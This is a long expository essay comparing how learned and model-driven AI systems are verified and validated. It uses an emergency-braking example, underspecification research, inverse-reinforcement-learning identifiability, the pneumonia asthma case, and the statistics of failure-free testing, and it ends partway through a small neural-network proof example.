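# Verifying and validating data-driven and model-driven AI systems, and choosing between them

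## Two ways to build a system and two ways to check it

Engineers verify and validate a system before they rely on it. Verification means checking that the system meets its specification, a written statement of required behaviour precise enough to check a system against. Validation means checking that the specification and its assumptions fit the system's purpose and the real world. Both practices are older than artificial intelligence, and both get harder when a computer produces actions that nobody listed in advance.

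How developers build a system may affect which parts of checking it are difficult. For a data-driven, or learned, system, they collect examples or define rewards, and an algorithm adjusts a function, usually a neural network, until it fits them. A model-driven system computes its behaviour from an explicit model, which is a human-written description of the world's states, dynamics, costs or rules.

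### One brake, built twice

In automatic emergency braking, for example, a computer has to apply the brakes in time when the car approaches a stationary obstacle, and not apply them when the road is clear.

An engineer who works from the equations of motion needs only a few quantities. Let v be the car's speed, τ the delay between the command and full braking, and a the deceleration that brakes and road can deliver. The car covers vτ during the delay and v²/(2a) while it slows, so it stops within

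d(v) = vτ + v²/(2a).

The engineer adds a margin m and writes a rule to brake when the distance to the obstacle falls to d(v) + m. With round figures of a = 8 m/s², τ = 0.25 s and m = 2 m, a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) brakes at 32 metres and stops 2 metres short.

A second team records a lot of driving (camera images, radar returns, speed) instead of writing an equation, and marks the moments when a driver braked hard. It then trains a neural network, a function with a fixed structure and a very large number of adjustable parameters, until the outputs match the marks. The trained function takes in images and readings and outputs "brake" or "don't brake". The 32-metre figure appears nowhere in it. If the car brakes at about that distance, it does so because the drivers in the recordings did something similar. The output may depend on the distance to the vehicle ahead or on its brake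 lights. Where short distances and lit brake lights coincided in the recordings, both policies fit the data equally well, which is called underspecification.

Data-driven methods are useful for tasks like recognizing pedestrians, because nobody has equations for what a pedestrian looks like. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes the trade-off more generally. Model-driven methods are interpretable and transfer well to new domains, but they work badly when the underlying laws are poorly understood or too complicated for people to write down. Data-driven methods suit those cases, but they may pick up spurious patterns that fail when conditions change.

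### Learners and solvers

*Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (Geffner, 2018) makes much the same distinction between two kinds of programs, learners and solvers. Both compute a function f that maps an input x to an output f(x). A learner derives f from data or experience. A solver needs no training. It takes a description of a problem as x and works out f(x) for that problem. A planner, for example, takes a starting situation, a goal and the effects of the available actions, and returns a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The braking rule is a solver simple enough for the engineer to do the algebra beforehand.

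A solver has to handle any problem of the type it accepts, whereas a learner, in Geffner's account, can deal with new problems only after experience of related ones. If the car is fitted with weaker brakes, the engineer changes one number, but the second team needs new recordings, or at least has to check whether the old ones will do. However, solvers need someone to supply the model, and the time a complete algorithm takes can grow exponentially with the number of variables in the problem.

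Geffner's description of learners as opaque and solvers as transparent fits typical cases, but many systems fall between the two. Even the engineer's value of 8 m/s² presumably came from measurements on a test track. *What is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) describes systems whose components reason from models, and adds that machine learning can generate those models from datasets. *A review of mechanistic learning in mathematical oncology* (Metzcar, Jutzeler and colleagues, 2024) places purely knowledge-driven and purely data-driven methods at opposite ends of a continuum. Near the knowledge-driven end, a researcher assumes that a tumour grows exponentially and fits the curve to a patient's scans. Near the data-driven end, a network with thousands of parameters approximates the same measurements without any theory of growth.

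*From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with Meta-Interpretive Learning* (Patsantzis, 2025) describes a more unusual mixture. A program learned a maze solver from a planning problem and a set of written rules about moves. The solver, which needs a map, then generated solved mazes, and from these the program learned a controller that needs no map. The controller is a short table that gives the direction to move and the next internal state, based on the current state and which neighbouring squares are open. Although this policy is learned, a person can read it in a minute. Opacity comes from a policy's size and form rather than from learning itself, and the networks that people use for driving or for reading medical images are too large and complex for anyone to read.

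### The terms, and two clashes of language

A policy is the mapping from what a system observes to what it does. The first brake's policy is the rule, which the engineer can state, while the second brake's policy is the trained function, which the team can run on any input but cannot state in a sentence.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Verification and Validation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) summarizes verification as the question "Did I solve the problem correctly?" and validation as "Did I solve the correct problem?" According to Pullum's *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, an article in a systems-engineering reference work, the definitions of both terms apply to AI unchanged. Engineers treat the AI part as a subsystem and check it and its interfaces as they would any other.

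Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that verification can in principle reach perfect accuracy but validation cannot. This is because verification compares a system with a document, both of which are finished, while validation compares that document with the world, which contains things nobody thought to include in the document.

"Validation" means different things in machine learning and engineering. Machine-learning practitioners routinely split their data into training, validation and test sets, as the Lamarr Institute's *Of Sisyphus and Heracles* describes. Developers keep the validation set out of training and use it to compare and tune candidate versions. A good score on it means that the function predicts well on data of the same origin as the training data. In engineering, validation includes checking whether data of that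 origin resemble the place where the system will work, and no split of the data can show this. The test set, which developers also keep out of training, provides a proper held-out test, but it has the same limit because its data come from the same origin.

"Model" is the other word with conflicting meanings. In machine learning, a model is usually the trained network. For Patsantzis, a model is a theory of the states of an environment and how actions change them, and a controller without one is "model-free", no matter how much it was trained. Metzcar and colleagues use the word for both the growth equation and the neural network. The difference matters here because a trained network belongs to the data-driven side of the comparison and a theory of the environment belongs to the model-driven side. "Explicit model" is a clear term for a description that people wrote, and "trained network" or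 "learned policy" is clear for the product of training.

### The statement that a checker tries to establish

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, set out formal verification, the mathematical proof that a property holds for every input or run in a stated set, as a procedure with three inputs. S is a description of the system. E is an environment model, a description of the surroundings under which the check takes place. Φ (the Greek letter phi) is the property that the system should have, in other words the specification. The statement in question is

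S ∥ E ⊨ Φ,

which reads: system S, running in environment E, satisfies property Φ. A verification tool returns yes or no. With a no it typically returns a counterexample, a run of the system in which the property fails, and some tools supply a proof with a yes.

For the engineer's brake, S is the rule, and Φ is the requirement that the car never touches the obstacle. This is similar to an example in Seshia and colleagues' paper, where a vehicle must keep a minimum distance from other objects while it moves. E is the set of assumptions that the obstacle stands still, the sensors report the true distance and speed, the delay is at most 0.25 s, and the road allows a deceleration of at least 8 m/s². Under these assumptions, d(v) + m metres remain when braking starts and the car uses at most d(v) of them, so at least m metres are left at every speed, which proves Φ.

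But the proof also requires that the obstacle come into view before the car is within d(v) + m of it. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van breaks that condition. The condition is an assumption, meaning a claim about the world or the system's users that a result depends on but the check does not test.

Verification checks whether S ∥ E ⊨ Φ is true, and validation checks whether E and Φ are the right ones. In the braking example, both have flaws that the proof does not reveal. E leaves out rain, and Φ is satisfied by a car that brakes hard every few seconds for no reason, which could cause a rear-end collision. A sensible Φ therefore also needs a clause about false alarms.

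### The thesis

The first claim under examination is that a data-driven system is harder to verify, because nobody wrote down its policy and whoever checks it must assume what that policy is. The second is that a model-driven system is harder to validate, because its modelling choices hide assumptions about the world.

Remarks close to each half of the comparison between the two kinds of system are fairly common. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (2023) says neural networks are hard to verify because they are black boxes, and also observes that any simulation's conclusions depend on its designer's assumptions. The second remark is about simulation, though, and a system that acts on a model is somewhat different. The comparison is a stronger claim than either remark and must be stated more exactly.

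In terms of the formula, the first half is a complaint about S and Φ. S is opaque because no one can tell from the network's parameters what the function will do across all the images a camera might deliver, even though every parameter is on a disk and anyone can compute the output for a given input. Bloomfield and Rushby trace this to how developers arrive at the function. They experiment on a limited set of examples, which leaves them without the understanding that conventional assurance relies on.

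Nobody wrote Φ. The nearest thing to it in training is an error or reward function, which is a number to minimize or maximize rather than a property that a system has or lacks. In a survey of engineers that Pullum cites, a leading complaint about machine learning was the lack of an oracle, a clear criterion for the right output on each input. *Toward a Methodology for the Verification and Validation of AI-Based Systems* describes the same difficulty in driving. People use symbols such as "pedestrian" and "junction" to state requirements and the operational design domain (the conditions in which a system is meant to work), while the learned components work on statistics.

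Part of this complaint goes too far. Seshia and colleagues agree that no one knows how to specify a module that tells humans from other objects in an image. They advise specifying the whole vehicle instead, because a requirement such as "keep a minimum distance" is straightforward to write and does not refer to any learned component. A checker can therefore often supply a Φ for the whole system after the fact, but still lacks one for the learned part.

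The second half of the thesis concerns E. A model-driven system has a version of E inside S, because the rule computes from it. The value of 8 m/s² is a claim about roads, and it sits in the braking rule. Suppose the checker takes the same value for the environment model. The statement S ∥ E ⊨ Φ is then true at every speed, by the one-line proof, and a simulator that uses the same equations will show no collision in a million runs. Now let it rain, so that the road gives only 5 m/s². The car hits the obstacle whenever

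(v²/2) × (1/5 − 1/8) > 2,

which means at any speed above about 26 km/h. At 72 km/h it needs 45 metres to stop, starts braking at 32, and is still doing about 41 km/h on impact. A false E has passed every check that anyone made against it.

This depends on the checker reusing the model. A tester who takes the car onto wet tarmac will find the fault in an afternoon, and anyone who reads the rule can see the 8 m/s² figure and question it. A better example of a hidden assumption is that the obstacle comes into view in time, because this appears nowhere in the rule.

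If the second team recorded only in dry weather, its learned network has a similar gap, and that gap can't be traced to a line of code. *A Unified Framework for Structured Flow Modeling* (2026) warns that even after successful verification, a data-driven model may never be fully validated, since real data can be noisy, biased or scarce and the assumptions may not match reality. Bloomfield and Rushby, writing about conventional engineering, rank identifying a system's assumptions about its environment among the most difficult and fault-prone parts of the work. The thesis therefore holds only if the assumptions behind model-driven systems are harder to find or test than those that come with a dataset.

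The phrase "must assume what that policy is" covers two assumptions that can fail separately. The first is that the data or the reward expresses the policy that people intended. The drivers in the recordings may have braked late, or not at all for cyclists, and a network that copies them perfectly will copy those mistakes. Similarly, if training penalises only collisions, a car that stays parked gets a perfect score.

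The other assumption is that the trained function carries out the policy that the data express. Even if every recorded driver brakes in good time for every cyclist, the function may fail to brake for a cyclist at dusk because few of the recordings were made at that hour. Recording better drivers would not help, but adding more recordings at dusk or testing for this gap might.

Only the second of these is a verification problem by the definitions given earlier. Whether the data express the right intention is a validation problem, because it concerns the standard itself, the stand-in for Φ. If most of the trouble with learned systems turned out to come from data that express the wrong intention, the first half of the thesis would have misclassified it as a verification problem.

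## Working out what a learned policy is meant to do

Kroll and Berzins (2022) state both halves of the thesis in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a technical report from the US Naval Postgraduate School. They consider data-driven systems easier to validate, because people can examine how the data came about, and model-driven systems easier to verify, because their explicit choices give the checker something to verify against. They reached this view by classifying systems and reviewing other people's work, so it is a considered opinion rather than an experimental finding.

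Kroll and Berzins begin their argument about verification with where specifications come from. For conventional software, engineers write down which outputs should go with which inputs, or which method the program must use. For a learned system, developers choose a dataset and a training objective, and the regularities that the algorithm extracts take the place of a written requirement. Kroll and Berzins call this an inductively defined specification. Anyone who checks the system against this specification alone is comparing the trained function with the examples it was trained on.

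Expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from written facts and rules, have a related problem. People write every rule but not the behaviour that results when the program combines them, so Kroll and Berzins describe the specification as implicit. Learned systems are therefore not the only ones that lack a complete written policy. But in an expert system, a person can trace an unwanted recommendation back to particular rules, and can read each rule and reject it.

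### What a thousand examples leave open

A small version of the braking problem shows how much a dataset can leave undecided. Suppose that ten yes/no features describe every situation the car can meet: whether something is ahead, whether it is close, whether it is dark, and so on. Ten features give 2^10 = 1,024 possible situations, and a policy assigns "brake" or "don't brake" to each. The recordings cover 1,000 of these, always with the same answer for the same situation. For the other 24, either answer fits the data, so the number of policies that agree with every example is

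2^24 = 16,777,216.

Two policies picked at random from this set disagree, on average, in 12 of the 24 situations. All 16.8 million policies get a perfect score on a held-out test, because its cases come from the same recordings and fall among the same 1,000 situations. Another year of recording can tell them apart only if the missing situations turn up.

The remedy is easy here, because someone can go through the 24 situations and decide what the car should do in each. A camera image has far more than twenty features, but even twenty features give 1,048,576 situations. If the data cover 1,000 of them, the number of policies that fit the data has about 315,000 digits.

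The count exaggerates the practical difficulty, because among the policies that fit the recorded answers, a learning algorithm tends to favour those that treat similar inputs alike. If "brake when something close is ahead" fits the 1,000 recorded answers, the algorithm may well learn that rule and give sensible answers in most of the other 24 situations. How far this tendency determines what real networks learn is an empirical question.

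### Identical training, different functions

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested this on networks for images, language and medical records. They repeated the same training procedure many times on the same data, changing only an arbitrary detail, usually the random seed, which fixes the computer's random choices. They confirmed that the networks did about equally well on held-out data. They then gave the networks stress tests, which are inputs designed to check one requirement.

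In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-classifying network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy on held-out test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose more than twentyfold, to 2.4 points. Held-out accuracy did not reliably predict which copies would cope better with pixelation. Even on the ordinary test images, any two copies gave different answers about 16% of the time, despite being about equally accurate.

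The medical results followed the same pattern. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease, which differed only in random starting values for the last stage of training, varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Another 15 networks predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records. When the researchers altered the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis, two networks that differed only in their random seed each changed many of their decisions, but mostly different ones.

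A mismatch between the training data and the place of use would give every copy much the same fault, so it doesn't explain why the copies differ. D'Amour and colleagues attribute the differences to underspecification, and their kidney experiment supports this. A network they trained without the time of day performed the same on held-out data as networks trained with it. The data had therefore allowed a policy that ignored the time of day, but nothing in the training procedure favoured it.

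These networks date from 2020 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about the size of the effect in today's much larger ones. D'Amour and colleagues also included 30 copies of a bigger image network that had first trained on a much larger collection. It was more accurate throughout, though its copies were not consistently more alike. They differed less than the ResNet-50 copies on pixelated images (0.8 points) but more on images with altered contrast (1.9 points against 0.8).

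Explicit models can have the same fault when people fit their parameters to data. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits an infectious period of 2.5 days with β = 0.6 and one of 10 days with β = 0.3 equally well. The model predicts that about 6% of the population has the disease at the peak in the first case and about 30% in the second.

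Epidemiologists can settle this by studying how long patients stay infectious, because D stands for something they can measure. A network's parameters usually have no such meaning, so an engineer who discovers that they are underdetermined doesn't know what to measure. This seems a better reason for the first half of the thesis than the fact that many policies fit the data.

### Inferring what people wanted

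A checker could try to recover the purpose behind the behaviour instead of examining the behaviour itself. Inverse reinforcement learning methods take recorded behaviour and work out a reward function that it would maximize. If only one reward function fit the behaviour, it would show what the recorded drivers were trying to achieve, and the checker could judge the trained function by that standard.

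Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, doesn't give a unique answer. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified a key difficulty, which is that a large set of reward functions all make the observed policy optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the extreme case of a constant reward, which makes every action equally good and so any behaviour optimal.

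Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much stays open for an agent that prefers better actions but chooses with some randomness. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, λ the weight on randomness, and γ a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Every reward function f that explains the policy then has the form

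f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the states s′ that may follow. The function v gives the value of being in each state, and it can be anything.

The braking example has 1,024 situations and two actions, so a reward function consists of 2,048 numbers. The policy supplies only 1,024 independent numbers, because the probabilities of braking and not braking in each situation add up to 1. Even if the checker knows exactly what the driver does in every situation, 1,024 numbers remain free, one for each situation.

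The free numbers reflect how hard it is to tell immediate rewards from future ones. A driver who slows before a junction may dislike speed there, or may dislike only the collision it could lead to. Both explanations can fit the same recordings. If the car gets better brakes, a driver who dislikes only the collision can safely slow down later, but one who dislikes speed near the junction has no reason to change.

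How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the checker wants the reward for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that someone who only wants to compute an optimal policy just needs a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. The remaining ambiguity is then harmless. Cao and colleagues want to predict what people would do in a changed environment, and for that purpose two rewards that agree on today's roads may not be interchangeable.

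More varied evidence narrows the set of possible rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour driven by the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines that reward up to a constant. The first seems hard to arrange with real drivers, but the second is a reason to record them in several cities and several kinds of vehicle. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that researchers have commonly responded to the ambiguity by adding assumptions until only one reward remains, and proposes describing the ambiguity instead. That is surely better for verification, since a checker who receives a single reward function cannot tell which alternatives the method discarded.

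### A true pattern that could have harmed patients

In all these examples, the data did not determine the answer. In a well-known medical case, the data supported a definite answer, but it was the wrong one for the task.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that used machine learning to predict a pneumonia patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset, they had an 86% chance of ranking a patient who died as riskier than one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a much simpler method based on a weighted sum of the features.

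The project also tried a program that learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers asked the doctors about this rule, and the doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than patients without asthma. A system that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have withheld the intensive care that lowered these patients' death rate.

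The researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same thing. They knew several ways to correct it, but they decided against using the networks on patients because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received more aggressive treatment and so have looked safer than they were. The team went ahead with logistic regression, in which they could change the weight on asthma directly.

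Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They trained a function that adds separate curves for individual features and a few pairs of features, so an expert can inspect each term. It scored 0.857, slightly better than the less readable methods in their comparison. The asthma effect appeared again, and an expert could easily see it and delete or redraw it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected a similar cause.

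The mistake was using deaths under existing treatment to decide who needs treatment. This wasn't underspecification, because the link between asthma and survival was real in the records. Including it helped predict the recorded outcomes accurately, and more patients from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the link.

*Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) adds that the unrepaired function is right for a health insurer, which wants to know how patients fare under the care they actually get, but wrong and dangerous for a doctor. The training data don't show which use the developers have in mind. By the definitions in the previous section, this is a failure of validation, although the opacity of the networks made it much harder to rule out similar failures. The case therefore only partly supports the idea that the main problem with learned systems is verification.

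### Writing a specification afterwards

If the data don't supply a specification, somebody has to write one afterwards. There are several ways to do this, but none produces the whole policy.

The most direct way to work out what a learned policy is meant to do is to state properties that any acceptable policy must have. *Open issues of validating AI components* treats this as one of two active lines of research, and gives the example that a vision component should recognize an object whatever its orientation. It is an undated course page and not a strong source. Kroll and Berzins call the result an imputed specification, one that people attach to a function that already exists. Checkers can then look for violations by testing or, for small networks, by mathematical proof.

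A partial property determines a policy's behaviour only in the cases it covers. In the braking example, a rule that fixes the answer in 10 of the 24 open situations still leaves 2^14 = 16,384 policies. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks which did well on one stress test often did no better than others on the next, so passing a few tests is weak evidence that a network meets untested requirements. Novak (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) Acquisition and Policy Implications*, mentions the expensive option of training many versions and keeping the one that does best on stress tests. This only helps if the tests represent what the application needs, which someone must still specify.

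Another approach is to list outcomes that must never happen, which the course page calls an "anti-spec". The simplest one for a car is to avoid accidents. Like Seshia and colleagues' whole-vehicle requirements, an anti-spec doesn't need to describe how the network recognizes anything. But the list may be incomplete, because someone has to think of each further clause, such as one ruling out a car that avoids accidents by staying parked.

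A list like this also needs assumptions about other road users, since no car can avoid every collision if other drivers can do anything. The IEEE 2846 standard provides a framework for such assumptions, including the speeds, accelerations and manoeuvres that a vehicle should expect from others. Writing these assumptions down makes the requirement checkable. They are also a small explicit model of traffic, so verifying a car with a learned policy brings in some of the hidden assumptions that the thesis associates with model-driven systems.

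Koopman and Widen, whose proposal the course page summarizes, would instead require an automated driver to match a competent human one. The comparison covers the whole task, including social norms and unexpected events that no list of properties would include. But nobody has written down what a competent or reasonable driver does. Courts have worked it out case by case over a long time, and they might take as long to do the same for machines. Until then, people can apply the standard to a particular incident after it happens, but it is much less useful for deciding in advance whether a system is fit to drive.

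Checkers can also try to extract readable rules from the trained function and have an expert review them. The pneumonia project came close to this, although its rules came from a separate program trained on the same data. Inferring that the neural networks had learned the same rules was reasonable for a pattern as strong as the asthma effect, but it is much less safe for patterns that the data constrain weakly, where even copies of one network can differ. A more basic limitation is that extracted rules describe what the function does, so a function that follows the asthma rule will pass any check against that rule. The rules become a specification only once someone who knows the subject has approved or changed them, as the doctors and researchers did.

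Finally, requirements can apply to the data instead of the function. Developers can compare the training set with the operational design domain and look for gaps, such as too few cyclists at dusk. Kroll and Berzins list questions for such a review:

- What information will the developers collect, and with which sensors?
- How will they define the categories, and who assigns the labels?
- What happens to missing or out-of-range values?
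- How quickly will the data go out of date?

Questions about the training data are easier to answer than questions about millions of parameters, and they can expose faults. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, because zero stood for "normal or not measured". But good coverage ensures only that suitable examples exist, not that the trained function treats them correctly. The asthma patients, for example, were in the data, with accurate records of whether they survived. And no practical dataset covers everything that can happen on a road.

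These methods fail in different ways, so combining them makes sense. Forbidden outcomes and partial properties give testers something definite to measure, but reviewing the rules and data is more likely to reveal a requirement that nobody had thought to write down.

### The unwritten policies of human experts

One could reasonably object that a learned system with a long record of good performance should not need a written policy, because people get licences without one, after training and a fairly short test. Doctors can't write down their complete policy for admitting patients, and driving examiners don't ask candidates for one.

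A short driving test works for people because examiners already know a great deal about how people behave. As the course page observes, the human standard relies on humans' understanding of other humans. The examiner doesn't need to check that a candidate who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will also stop for one in a blue coat. The examiner can also ask a candidate why she slowed down, and her answer will usually have some connection to the real reason.

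D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that little of this applies to trained networks. Their networks had the same design, the same training data and nearly the same score, but behaved differently when the images changed. An examiner who had tested one network thoroughly would have had little reason to trust another, and even less basis for predicting how either would handle an input unlike those in the test. Installing exact copies of one trained network in many cars avoids these differences, but every car then shares any faults that network has.

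The objection succeeds against a strict reading of the thesis. A missing written policy can't be what makes a system unverifiable, because surgeons are licensed without one. The checker needs a justification for extending test results to untested cases. Long familiarity with people provides much of that justification, but for a learned system the checker has to get it from further testing or proof.

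## Verifying a learned policy by testing and by proof

Testing doesn't require access to a system's internals, so it suits a policy that nobody can read. The tester runs the system many times and counts the failures. The best possible result is no failures, and a short calculation shows how strongly that result supports the system's reliability.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and one use has no influence on the next. The probability of n uses without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. A high p makes a clean record unlikely, so a tester who gets one can rule out high values. The usual convention is to rule out every p that gave the clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest value left satisfies

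(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After n failure-free trials, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. If the rate were 3/n, the tester would expect three failures, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5%.

A team can show that an emergency brake fails at most once in 1,000 uses by recording about 3,000 successful stops in a row, which is tedious but possible on a test track. Showing that it fails at most once in 100 million hours would take 300 million hours without a failure. That is 34,000 years for a single car, or almost three and a half years for 10,000 cars running day and night, and one failure in the fleet would mean a longer test.

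In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli worked through an example of software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such software fails about once in 10 billion hours. A tester would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

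Slow systems are an exception. If a program handles one input a day and a test machine can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard takes about 1.3 years. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so its testing can't be shortened this way. A network that reads a few medical scans a day looks like a better candidate, but a doctor would have to check each answer. Butler and Finelli point out that determining whether an answer is correct often takes longer than running the program.

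Fixing faults as they turn up doesn't shorten the required testing much either. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a command and control system whose developers repaired it after every failure during testing. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, which leaves those that rarely cause failures. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

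A 95% confidence level is also easy to misread as a promise about future use. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and watches a system run for t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability that it will run for a further t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, there is only an even chance of another 1,000. To be 99% sure of the next 1,000 hours, an observer first needs 99,000 hours without failure. An observer who starts with a favourable opinion of the system needs fewer, but most of their confidence then comes from that opinion rather than from the test. In one example, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but is willing to test for only 1,000, must more or less believe in the million hours before the test begins.

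### Independent trials, representative conditions, an unchanged system

The 3/n bound holds only if the trials are independent, the test conditions represent real use, and the system stays the same.

A large test can provide much weaker evidence if its trials are not independent. Suppose the 3,000 successful stops came from driving past the same 30 junctions 100 times each, and that whether the brake works depends largely on the junction's layout. The test is then closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000, and the bound is one failure in ten rather than one in 1,000. Counting video frames as trials is even worse, since thirty frames from the same second show nearly the same scene.

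Unrepresentative conditions have a similar effect. Suppose that 30 of the 3,000 stops took place at dusk, and that a customer does a fifth of her driving at dusk. Thirty stops without a failure only limit the failure rate at dusk to about one in ten. Even if the brake never fails by day, her overall failure rate could be as high as one in 50, twenty times the figure the team would quote.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) builds this dependence into its definition of a network's error, which adds up the network's mistakes over all possible inputs and weights each one by how often that input occurs in use. The same network therefore has a different failure rate in each place where people use it, and a checker can't calculate that rate without knowing the input frequencies there. Finding out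 those frequencies is a matter of validation, so even a simple failure rate depends on an assumption about how often each input occurs.

Retraining produces a new function, so strictly speaking the count of failure-free operation restarts at zero. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about repairs to ordinary software. A repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it could make the program, and the only way they see to gain confidence in the repair is to run the program for a long time afterwards. A programmer who changes three lines can at least argue that the rest of the program is unchanged, but retraining can change every parameter of a network at once. D'Amour and colleagues' experiments showed that even networks from the same training procedure can behave differently.

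The old record still seems to provide some evidence, since a training procedure that has produced ten good networks will probably produce an eleventh. Littlewood and Strigini give the expected probability of another success as (n + 1)/(n + 2) when a development method has succeeded n times out of n and nothing else is known about it. After ten good networks that is 11/12. The remaining one in twelve chance that the next network falls short is acceptable for a film recommender but too high for a brake.

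A team can recover some of the lost evidence overnight by running all its recorded inputs through the new network. This works for single decisions but not for whole drives, because a car that brakes earlier than its predecessor ends up somewhere else and meets different traffic.

### How far driving mileage has come

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the same calculation to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. A company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

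That figure assumes perfect performance. To measure a death rate of this size to within 20%, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or around 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could establish how safe these cars are, in terms of deaths, by test-driving them before release. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

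Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now has around 200 times as many miles. Its published figures for its five operating areas add up to about 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the number in the 2016 calculation. At the 2013 American death rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over that distance, although the comparison is rough because the national rate includes rural roads and motorways. Only a record with no deaths would meet the standard at this mileage. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, because a single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

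The evidence is much stronger for serious injuries. Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a difference of 55 crashes. This implies about three such crashes for Waymo's cars and about 58 for human drivers, a gap too large for luck to plausibly explain. The comparison is Waymo's own, but Quartz (2026) reports that the research behind the company's safety figures has passed peer review and that federal authorities receive the fleet's crash data.

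Kalra and Paddock's argument has therefore weakened somewhat for injuries, which they had always considered easier to demonstrate, but much less for deaths. Waymo (2026) reported a total of just over 220 million miles through the end of March, so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, reaching 8.8 billion miles would take more than 40 years.

The conditions for the bound matter here too. According to Quartz, analysts say the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, so the record has little bearing on a snowy mountain pass. Developers also keep revising learned components, which Bensalem and colleagues list among the main obstacles to assuring them. Miles that an earlier version of the software drove are evidence about that version. The cars also drove all these miles after they were already doing the task on public roads, so a regulator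 who has to decide beforehand is in much the same position as in 2016.

This arithmetic is not specific to learned systems. Butler and Finelli, like Littlewood and Strigini, were writing about hand-written programs, and a test record without failures is equally strong evidence for a planner and a neural network. If learned systems are harder to verify, it must be because of the other evidence available.

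For conventional software, that evidence includes a specification, readable code and sometimes a reasonable hope that the program contains no faults, which a clean test record supports. Bensalem and colleagues think this hope is unrealistic for learned components, because their failures are too easy to find. Mechanical engineers can test a beam at twice the normal load and conclude that it will also carry the normal load. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software has no comparable scale of stress, because its failures come from particular combinations of events. Software testers therefore need some other way to reason about inputs they have not tried.

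### Proving a property of a small network

Formal verification covers every input in a stated set, including those that no tester would think of. For neural networks, it works best on those whose units each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and then apply the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Take a network with two such units,

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

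where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that a positive output would release the brakes, so the property to prove is that y is never above 0.

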